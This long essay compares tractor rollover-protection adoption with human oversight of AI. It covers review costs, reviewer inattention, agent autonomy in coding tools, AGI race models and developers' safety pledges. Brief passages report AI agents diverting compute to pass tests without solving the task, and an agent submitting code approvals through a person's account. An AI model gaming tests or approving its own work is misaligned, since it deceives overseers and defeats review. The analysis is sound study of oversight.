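A federal rule already covered some employees. The eCFR's *Roll-over protective structures (ROPS) for tractors used in agricultural operations* requires employers to provide a protective structure and a seat belt on tractors built after October 25, 1976, if an employee drives them. The rule exempts some uses, such as driving a low tractor in an orchard where a tall structure would catch on the trees. It doesn't apply to a farmer who drives his own tractor. Congress also bars the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)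 from enforcing it on farms with 10 or fewer employees, unless they run a camp for temporary workers. OSHA does not count a farmer's relatives as employees.

Tractors last a long time, so the new standard took decades to reach most farms. CDC's *Preventing Death and Injury in Tractor Overturns with Roll-Over Protective Structures* (2009) reports that the share of tractors with rollover protection rose from 38 percent in 1993 to 51 percent in 2004 and 59 percent in 2006. *Key factors for successful implementation of the National Rollover Protection Structure Rebate* reports that about 40 to 50 percent of tractors on American farms still lack it.

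Tractor overturns killed 1,538 American farmers and farm workers between 1992 and 2007, or 96 a year (Myers and Hendricks 2010, *Agricultural Tractor Overturn Deaths*). The death rate per worker fell by 28.5 percent over the period. From 2003 to 2007, the United States had roughly 1.8 overturn deaths a year per 100,000 tractors, a little more than Sweden had in the late 1970s.

Family members died in tractor rollovers at almost six times the rate of hired workers. The rate for hired workers, whom the federal rule partly covers, fell by 57.5 percent, while the rate for family members showed no clear decline. This fits the idea that the rule helped, but hired workers also tend to be younger and to work on different kinds of farms. After Myers and Hendricks adjust for age, region and whether a farm raises crops or livestock, family members still have about four times the risk. Tractor age could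 explain some of the remaining difference.

Washington State went further than the federal government. By 2006 it was the only state that required farmers to add rollover protection to tractors built before 1976, and it enforced its rules on small farms too. *A Survey of Tractors and Rollover Protective Structures in Washington State* (Spielholz, Sjostrom and colleagues, 2006) found that 30 percent of these old tractors had protection, more than surveys elsewhere had generally found for tractors of that age. But farmers who obey a rule about equipment may still not use all of it. Only 15 percent of all the tractors surveyed had both protection and a driver who wore a seat belt at least sometimes.

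### Why farmers didn't add protection

Retrofitting a tractor with a rollover protective structure cost an average of $935 around 2010. Some owners could not buy one because in 1993 about 600,000 of the 3 million unprotected tractors had no commercial structure designed for them, according to *Statistics and Epidemiology of Tractor Fatalities* (Myers, Snyder and colleagues, 1998). Many tractors built before 1966 have rear axles too weak to hold one.

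When Spielholz and colleagues asked Washington farmers the main reason their tractors lacked rollover protection, 59 percent cited the type of work or overhead obstacles, and 25 percent said that no structure was available or that it didn't fit. Only 9 percent said it was too expensive. Washington grows a lot of apples, so overhead obstacles probably matter less in most other states.

In New York, farmers agreed that rollover protection was important, but three quarters were not considering retrofitting their tractors. In long interviews, owners of small farms showed a high tolerance for risk and often denied that they were in danger themselves. They also worried about the cost and found it complicated to compare, order and ship the right kit.

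A long safe record can make this denial seem reasonable. If the yearly risk of dying is 1 in 22,000, about 99.8 percent of drivers will survive 40 years on an unprotected tractor. Nearly all of them can conclude from experience that they know how to avoid an overturn.

### Rebates and publicity

Murphy and colleagues review several attempts to persuade farmers to retrofit their tractors. Soon after 1985 the large manufacturers jointly advertised retrofits in magazines and on the radio, with disappointing results. For 15 years the Virginia Farm Bureau, a farmers' organization, offered money toward the cost. About 400 owners accepted, covering roughly 0.6 percent of the state's unprotected tractors. Such programs generally paid between $150 and $500.

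Researchers in Kentucky used publicity and prize drawings to encourage farmers in two counties to retrofit their tractors with rollover protection. Farmers there retrofitted at least 81 tractors, about 20 times as many as in the year before. The comparison with other counties was less clear, because a fatal rollover in one of them had led a local dealer to promote retrofits himself.

New York made the most thorough attempt. Its program paid 70 percent of the cost, at first up to $600, and ran a hotline to find the right kit for each tractor. It advertised with messages that researchers had tested on farmers. The approach worked in a controlled trial, and the state then expanded it. In the first year, more than 1,000 farmers called, 356 committed to ordering a kit, and 268 completed the installation. After 34 months, the program had protected over 700 tractors, only about 0.9 percent of those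 in the state that needed protection.

The program later spread, and since 2006 it has helped 3,700 farmers in 27 states. That is a tiny number compared with the 1.7 million unprotected tractors that Murphy and colleagues counted nationally.

Rebates worked much better in Australia, where they came with a legal requirement. *Deconstruction of farm machine-related safety interventions* reports that the share of unprotected tractors there fell from 24 to 7 percent even before the new rules took full effect. The requirement probably explains most of the difference, although the Australian program also started with fewer unprotected tractors.

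### What protection is worth to one farmer

Between 2002 and 2007, about 4.5 people a year died in overturns for every 100,000 unprotected tractors. If a structure prevents 70 percent of these deaths and the tractor lasts another 20 years, a $935 retrofit costs

$$\frac{\$935}{20\times0.000045\times0.7}\approx\$1.5\text{ million}$$

for each death it prevents. One farmer, in other words, pays $935 to avoid a 1 in 1,600 chance of a death on his tractor. If the driver always wears a seat belt, the figure drops to about $1 million. Myers, Snyder and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $825,000 for common tractor models. Spielholz and colleagues call costs of $500,000 to $900,000 comparable to those of other safety measures.

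The calculation leaves out injuries, so it understates the value of a retrofit. The Kentucky survey recorded 15 permanent disabilities and 53 other hospital stays alongside the 24 deaths on unprotected tractors.

For many farmers, rollover protection is worth buying but not an obvious bargain. At the average risk, it would cost about $6 million per death prevented for a farmer who plans to retire and scrap his tractor in five years. But between 2003 and 2007, farmers and farm workers aged 75 or older died in overturns at about four times the average rate.

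The farmer and his relatives bear most of the loss. Family members accounted for 88 percent of the deaths that Myers and Hendricks studied. Penn State Extension's *Rollover Protection for Farm Tractor Operators* says that 7 in 10 farms go out of business within five years of a fatal overturn. That figure overstates the accident's effect, since about half of farms with operators aged 65 or older would close within five years anyway, at the exit rates the Department of Agriculture found for 1978 to 1997. Still, a farmer who saves money by going without rollover protection may be risking the whole business.

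### Did competition keep the roll bars off?

A roll bar doesn't let a farmer charge more for his wheat, so competition could in principle discourage him from buying one. Whether it forces him to go without depends on the cost. In the invented wheat market, once nearly all farms have tractors, a tractor farm makes $110 a year and a horse farm loses $100. If safety equipment cost $10 a year, a farmer with a tractor might be tempted to save the money, but he could afford the equipment and still make $100. If his rivals went without it, he would lose money by buying it only if it cost more than $110 a year.

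Real roll bars were cheap by this standard. Spread over 20 years, the $935 cost was about $47 a year before interest, far less than most working farms would lose by giving up their tractors. So competition could force a farmer to adopt the tractor without forcing him to use it unsafely. The same may not be true of AI, because paying people to check a system's output may use up much of what the system saves.

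Protection was least common on small farms, part-time farms and farms with low sales. This also counts against competition as the main reason farmers went without it, because a part-time farmer with a wage from another job has less need to match his rivals' costs than someone who lives entirely from farming. The evidence isn't decisive, since the part-time farmer may also have an older tractor and less money to spend on the farm.

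Rebates are a better test. If farmers had wanted protection but went without it to keep up with their neighbors, a rebate of 70 percent of the cost should have attracted far more than 1 percent of them in three years. Swedish farmers should also have welcomed a rule that imposed the cost on all of them, but they opposed it. Cost, inconvenience, habit and a low estimate of their own risk probably all kept farmers from installing protection.

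Competition may have mattered more among manufacturers. A company that included the structure in every tractor before 1985 would have had to charge more than a rival that left it out, or accept a lower profit. Once the whole industry adopted the standard, no company faced that disadvantage. This is only a plausible reading. Manufacturers may also have waited because buyers weren't asking for protection.

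### When someone else bears the danger

A farmer who leaves off a roll bar mostly endangers himself and his family, but much of the harm from an AI system can fall on customers or strangers, so its adopter has less private reason to pay for safety. Retrofitting roll bars costs $1.5 million per death prevented. If a farmer bore only a tenth of the loss from each death, a retrofit would be worth the cost to him only if the full loss were at least $15 million.

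People sometimes pay to protect others, and the New York farmers gave the safety of relatives and hired workers as a strong reason to retrofit. But wanting to protect others doesn't always lead to a purchase in time. AgriNews' *ROPS needed on older farm equipment* (2026) describes the death of Taylor VanderWeele, a 14-year-old killed in 2009 when an old tractor without rollover protection overturned.

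## What competition does to human oversight of AI

Most working farms could afford a roll bar even if their rivals didn't buy one. But human oversight of AI takes people's time, which can cost much more than the AI itself, so a firm that checks everything its AI produces may have far higher costs than a rival that checks little.

### What checking costs

Suppose an AI system does a task for $c$, and a person can review the result for $h$. If a firm reviews a share $r$ of its results, the average task costs it

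$$c+rh.$$

Suppose several firms summarize contracts for clients. An employee used to write each summary for $40. Now AI writes one for $4, and an employee can check it in 20 minutes for $16. A firm that reviews every summary spends $20 on each, while a firm that reviews a tenth of them spends an average of $5.60. If the AI's cost per summary, $c$, then falls to $0.40, the first firm spends $16.40 and the second $2.00. The difference is still $14.40, but the first firm now spends more than eight times as much as the second, up from less than four times, and almost all of its spending is on review.

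Review also causes most of the delay. The AI finishes a summary in a minute, but an employee can check only about 24 a day. To keep up with 240 orders a day, the careful firm needs ten reviewers and its rival needs one.

Errors also cost money. Let $p$ be the share of summaries in which the AI makes a serious error, $d$ the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and $L$ what each missed error costs the firm. The full cost of a summary is then

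$$c+rh+p(1-rd)L.$$

Reviewing one more summary costs $h$ and prevents an expected loss of $pdL$, so review pays if

$$pdL>h.$$

The price of AI, $c$, doesn't appear in this condition, so review is just as worthwhile when AI gets cheaper, even though it becomes a larger share of the firm's costs. Review becomes less worthwhile as AI gets more reliable, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch.

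In the table, AI again costs $4 a summary, reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, and each missed error does $1,000 of damage.

| AI's error rate | Share of the damage the firm pays for | Cost per summary, all reviewed | Cost per summary, a tenth reviewed | Missed errors per 1,000, all reviewed | Missed errors per 1,000, a tenth reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | $30.00 | $51.60 | 10 | 46 |
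| 1% | All | $22.00 | $14.80 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 5% | A fifth | $22.00 | $14.80 | 10 | 46 |

A firm that pays for all the damage saves no money by reviewing less when the AI's error rate is above 2 percent. At 1 percent, the firm saves money by reviewing only a tenth of the AI's work, and its clients suffer slightly fewer errors than when it checked everything from a worse AI. Less oversight therefore doesn't always mean more harm. In the last row, however, the AI is no better than before. The firm reviews less only because other people bear most of the damage, and they suffer 46 errors instead of 10.

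Competition does the most harm in this last case. If rivals that review only a tenth of their summaries push the price down to $14.80, a firm that reviews everything loses $7.20 on each summary, even though AI with full review costs little more than half as much as writing by hand. A firm with no rivals has the same incentive to review less, since it would also save $7.20 per summary, but it could afford to keep reviewing everything and accept a lower profit.

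A firm can reduce the trade-off by choosing which summaries to review. If the riskiest-looking tenth contains 60 percent of the errors, reviewing only those summaries catches 48 percent of all errors. If the error rate is 1 percent and the firm pays for all the damage, a summary then costs $10.80, which is less than when the firm reviews every summary or a random tenth of them.

The damage may also spread well beyond a firm's clients. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. The agents divert some computing capacity from the work their owners want, for example to pass a test without solving the problem behind it. As the total diverted grows, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely, and no firm takes account of its own contribution to that risk.

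In Pinter's model, more checking by every firm doesn't necessarily help. It raises wages, which makes the agents' useful work less profitable and partly cancels the benefit. But people could be better off if all the firms together moved a little spending from AI capacity to checking. The result about wages depends on Pinter's assumption that an agent's objective includes its owner's profit, which may not hold for real systems.

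### Paying people to look for rare errors

The $16 in the example buys a reviewer's time but doesn't guarantee attention. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, showed that it costs more to keep reviewers attentive as AI becomes more reliable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that reviewers have to put effort into examining work that is almost always correct.

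Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the reasoning formally. An employer can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it pays for correct results. But careful reading improves a result only when the AI has made an error. Suppose that reading a summary carefully takes extra effort that the reviewer values at $2, and catches 80 percent of errors. A bonus of $R$ for each correct summary makes this worthwhile only if

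$$0.8\,pR\geq 2.$$

The bonus has to be at least $50 if the AI errs in 5 percent of summaries, $250 if it errs in 1 percent, and $2,500 if it errs in 0.1 percent. The employer would pay the bonus for almost every summary, since almost all are correct even if nobody reads them, and no firm would spend that much to prevent an occasional $1,000 error.

Yin and his co-authors prove that more complicated bonuses based only on accuracy may slow the rise in necessary pay, but it still rises without limit as errors become rarer. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that pay can't be negative. Real reviewers may also take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs. An employer that could fine a reviewer $2,500 for each missed error would seldom have to fine a careful one, but few people would accept such a contract.

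As a solution, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If the firm plants an error in 5 percent of summaries and pays $50 for each one caught, a careful reviewer earns an average of $2 per summary, however reliable the AI is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to look only for the fakes.

Without such a scheme, Knowledge at Wharton expects that some firms will delay using AI, some will rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, and some will prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A firm can face this problem without any competitors, but competition makes it worse if rivals respond by dropping review and cutting prices.

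### Letting agents act without approval

Some of the best data on how closely people supervise AI agents come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code's original settings required the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

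Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though not every interruption is oversight. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing information (32 percent), but in 17 percent of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

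Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex, partly because approving each step is impractical when there are many. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could see only part of its customers' systems.

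By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests turned off. That August, Anthropic made an automated check the default way to decide whether most actions could go ahead on several subscription plans. Users can still choose to approve each action themselves.

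But people still used some judgment. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan requires one decision about the whole job, whereas permission requests may require dozens of small ones.

### How much AI-written code people review

Software projects record who checked each change, so researchers can measure review better there than in most other work. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a person or an AI agent proposes a change through a pull request. Others can comment on it, approve it or ask for corrections before someone merges it into the project.

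*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. But many projects review few pull requests from anyone. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 71 percent of the agents' received a review, compared with 65 percent of the people's. AI tools did many of these reviews. Humans reviewed 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the people's.

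About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on AI agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2 percent of their comments on people's pull requests.

Whether human oversight is weakening depends partly on who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the AI agents' pull requests that projects merged had no human reviewer. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward 14 percent, the usual rate for people's code. But for 40 percent of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who was using the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

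Some projects are stricter with AI agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares how the same maintainers treated pull requests from agents and from people. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89 percent of agents' pull requests and 95 percent of people's, but approved 35 percent of agents' and 53 percent of people's. In five of the projects, almost all the agents' changes came from one product, Devin. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on code written by people.

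Individual reviewers seem to become more lenient toward AI agents' code as they gain experience reviewing it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of people's code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

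Yu and his co-authors suspect that habit made the reviewers less careful, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that approvals rise with experience, but the wording of reviewers' comments did not show the predicted drop in effort.

### What reviewers miss

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the actions they approve are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after seeing 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

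Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not harm their own files. People may be more careful with their employer's data. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with repeated requests making people less attentive.

People can also try to check and still miss the problem. In an experiment with 36 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks that could not expose the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Better displays may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster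 and felt more confident, but were no more accurate overall.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished work can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise while the agents work. This would let them stop some actions before they did damage, but it would take even more of their time.

Firms also have less reason to pay for poor review. If the reviewers of contract summaries caught only 13.6 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, full review would save more than it cost only when the AI's error rate was above about 12 percent. A firm might then reasonably cut human review and look for a better way to catch errors, even if it paid for all the damage the errors caused.

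### Competition or convenience?

Most of this evidence shows people checking less because checking is tedious. A programmer who turns off permission requests avoids dozens of interruptions, whether or not her employer has a rival. The paid testers weren't competing with anyone, and many of the projects on GitHub give their software away.

Competition may have more influence on how much there is to check. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, and in many of them programmers complained that agents produce code faster than people can review it. Some said this led reviewers to skim, and others said that long days of reviewing exhausted them. A company may generate so much code because a rival keeps releasing new features, or because code has become cheap to produce. The programmers' accounts don't show which reason matters more.

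Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of the automated check complete about 25 percent more pull requests. If the check caused the difference, a software company that approved every action by hand could fall behind its rivals. But teams that were already more productive may have started using the check sooner.

Competition is easier to see among the companies that make coding tools. Programmers dislike interruptions, so a tool that interrupts them less can win customers. In its announcement, Anthropic compares how well its tool and OpenAI's resist hijacking, which suggests that developers compete on safety too.

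Researchers could test whether competition reduces oversight by following similar firms as a cheap rival enters some of their markets and seeing whether those firms begin reviewing less. None of these studies does that. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon's result as a reason that a check on automation is weakening, but point out that earlier research had not modeled how firms' choices affect one another. Their own model covers layoffs and lost sales, not review. The claim that competition reduces oversight therefore rests mainly on cost calculations, which depend on who pays for errors.

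### What keeps people checking

Liability can make a firm pay for damage that would otherwise fall on others. In the last row of the table, the firm pays $200 of each $1,000 loss and saves money by reviewing only a tenth of its summaries. If courts made it pay more than $400 of each loss, full review would be cheaper. Its rivals would face the same liability, so they could no longer undercut it by skipping review.

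*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes from a model that firms check AI's work too little whenever liability is imperfect. One reason is that each firm's checking also produces legal precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use for free. The paper predicts that under stronger liability, firms would compete partly on having enough capital to cover claims and reliable data that makes checking cheaper, so competition would reward some kinds of oversight.

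But liability improves oversight only if reviewers can catch the errors. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making an AI system's operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. If monitoring achieves little, holding the developer liable may make more sense, since the developer can improve the system. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, analyze how to divide liability between an AI's manufacturer and the person who uses its advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, seems to depend partly on whether people are accountable for the outcome.

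Insurance could support review or weaken it. In the first row of the table, expected losses are $10 per summary with full review and $46 with a tenth reviewed. An insurer that could observe how much firms review might charge a firm that reviews only a tenth $36 more per summary, far more than the $14.40 the firm saves on reviewers. An insurer that charged everyone the same premium would remove a firm's financial reason to review. Insurers also need past claims to set accurate premiums, and a new technology has only a short record of them.

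Customers who demand checks may get only the appearance of them. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup whose prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each software change. Over the next two weeks, every change met this rule on paper, but 27 percent had only approvals that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which.

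A law can require all competitors to leave certain decisions to humans, as Illinois does for therapists' treatment decisions. But it can more easily require a person to sign off on a decision than to consider it carefully. Similarly, Washington farmers often had roll bars on their tractors but left their seat belts unfastened.

AI can also make human review cheaper. If AI that flags doubtful passages cut the cost of checking a contract summary from $16 to $4, full review would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent. But if a separate AI checker working alone caught 60 percent of the errors before a person saw them, an error rate of 5 percent would fall to 2 percent, where human review at $16 only breaks even. With a slightly better checker, human review would cost the firm more than it saved. That could be good for clients, unless the AI and its checker tend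 to miss the same errors.

### The argument about gradual disempowerment

So far, the harm has come from single errors, but Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society through many seemingly sensible decisions to rely on AI. They think this could happen without a sudden breakthrough or an AI that tries to seize power, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning permanent ruin for humanity.

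Their argument starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, organizations that keep people in their decisions become slower and more expensive than those that don't. Competition rewards organizations that remove people, and the organizations that survive have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that depend less on workers may use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

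*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while AI still needed people for difficult cases, the process might stop partway. This objection weakens the longer AI keeps improving, but future progress is uncertain.

Another reply is that people decide how much autonomy to give AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design choice, separate from its abilities. That is true of any single product, but Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a developer who chooses less autonomy may lose customers to one who chooses more. The reply therefore depends on whether developers can resist that pressure.

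People can also hand over a task without losing control of it. A business owner who stops approving every purchase can still dismiss the purchasing manager. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do. Owners and voters could keep the final say even if AI made most everyday decisions.

This reply works only while people can still judge AI's work and take over when necessary. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people learn by dealing with AI's failures and lose skill when they leave cases to the machine. The more reliable the AI, the fewer failures people can learn from, so they have to work a larger share of cases themselves to stay competent. By the model's estimate, radiologists would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI. The problem would disappear only if people learned as much from checking a correct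 answer as from diagnosing a failure.

Few hospitals could afford to maintain their radiologists' skills if their rivals let AI read most scans. Each could save money by letting those skills fade and planning to hire experts if the AI failed. But if every hospital did this, there might be too few experts left to hire, just as a farmer who wanted to return to horses in the 1940s would have found few young ones for sale.

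The evidence is strongest for the first part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. As people gain experience with agents, they let them take more steps alone, though often for convenience. The code-review studies have conflicting results on whether people are checking less overall, and they don't measure whether companies and governments are becoming less responsive to people. A government could require an official to sign every decision and still become less responsive if its officials no longer understand what they are approving.

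## When developers and governments can hold back

A firm that uses AI can decide how carefully to check it, but the developer decides when to release it and how much to test it first. If competition forces developers to rush, careful customers can only partly make up for it. Several economists have modeled when firms would hold back, with different results on whether competition always makes them move too fast.

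### More firms, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. The key assumption is that finishing first is enormously valuable. If more firms share the same total budget, each spends a larger part of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

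When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, all of them keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for them. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost every firm $200 billion, and the firm that wins the race to build it gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose $20 billion by building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm expects to lose $80 billion if it stays out and only $50 billion if it joins the race with an even chance of winning.

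*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that players will race however large the catastrophe is, because they suffer it either way. In this example, that conclusion holds only if joining the race doesn't change the risk. If a second racer pushes the risk above 52 percent, the firm does better by staying out. If the catastrophe would cost each firm $2 trillion, an increase of 1.5 percentage points is enough to keep it out. So the size of the catastrophe matters to a firm that thinks its conduct affects the odds.

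In the Chicago model, a firm can also sometimes slow its rivals down by credibly committing to go slower itself. That contradicts the common view that a rival will race whatever anyone else does.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition always favors speed in the Chicago model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it can also make firms delay release. In their model, two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and release it later if the test finds nothing wrong. An early release reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw a dangerous one after the first period. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives, because it has gathered user data and users dislike switching.

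Suppose a safe system earns $100 million in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs $100 million in liability. If both firms are selling, they split these amounts equally unless one of them had a head start. The systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 55 percent chance that they are unsafe. Private tests catch every unsafe system. The table gives one firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

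| Later market share of a firm that releases early alone | Both wait | Both release early | It releases early, rival waits | It waits, rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 |

The two firms together always earn the most if both wait. But when a head start is worth 90 percent of the market, each firm earns more by releasing early whatever the other does, so both rush. At 70 percent, each does best by copying the other, so they may both wait, or both rush for fear of missing out. At 60 percent, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

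Similar systems make a race more likely. If the two systems' risks were unrelated, a firm would not release early while its rival waited, even for a 90 percent share. The rival's system would often turn out to be unsafe, and the firm would then have no competitor to beat.

Firms wait to release their systems when private tests are weak. Suppose tests catch only 80 percent of unsafe systems, a system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and a head start is worth 60 percent of the market. Each firm would make $10 million if both released early and $9.2 million if both waited. But a firm that waits while its rival releases early makes $16 million, because it learns from the rival's experience whether its own system is safe. The rival makes only $4 million, so neither firm wants to go first.

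This is slower than is best for the firms' profits, but it may not be too slow for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do far more damage than the firms would pay for, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if nobody releases early.

### Slow adoption without a race

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider a new technology that makes output grow faster in the industries that use it but may lead to a disaster, after which some of those industries can't go back to the old method. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The key assumption is that this confidence grows at the same rate however few industries use the technology.

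In one of their examples, there is initially a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year, it would do damage worth one to five times the output of each industry still using the technology, and half of the users would be unable to stop. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, about 3 percent of industries should be using it after 20 years and about 78 percent after 40. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, only about 30 percent should be using it after 40 years. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the damage it could do grows with its abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the benefits expected over the long future.

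In the model, private firms adopt too soon because they don't bear all the damage. In an industry where the damage would be four times output and firms would bear half of it, society would be best off waiting about 40 years, but firms would adopt after about 29. Rivalry doesn't contribute to this result, because each industry has a single representative firm, which ignores harm to other people just as a monopolist would.

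The models lead to different conclusions about waiting largely because they rest on different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just as much while they wait, so early use has no value as an experiment. Choi and colleagues assume that a release teaches more than a test, and that a firm can undo it. The assumption that a release can be undone is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but not for a system that helps someone make a weapon, because withdrawing the system wouldn't take back the instructions.

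They also disagree about whether having fewer firms would make the race safer. Mergers could do so in the Chicago model, but Choi and colleagues show that even a monopolist will release too early if it pays for too little of the harm.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the 2023 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations unilaterally.

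Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare because it looked likely. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

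Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies were still inconclusive, and more powerful models were out before the studies finished. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards; a RAND report called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible." A developer without rivals would face most of these problems too.

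Under its old policy, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, mainly to keep people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it describes their cost as reasonable. It therefore gave up the pledge because of a loss it expected rather than one it had suffered, much as Dafoe's theory predicts. Its forecast may have been right, but nobody can check what rivals would have done during a pause that never happened.

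The rivals' response was mildly encouraging. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. This fits the Chicago model's prediction that restraint can spread, although adopting a policy doesn't prove that either company slowed down.

Anthropic's pledge was also too easy to revise to be a good test of that prediction. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions of the policy included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A rival who read the warning had less reason to believe Anthropic would stop.

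OpenAI had a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own. To do so, it had to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Such a clause keeps a careful company from losing to a careless one, but if every developer has this kind of clause, a single careless release can lower standards throughout the industry.

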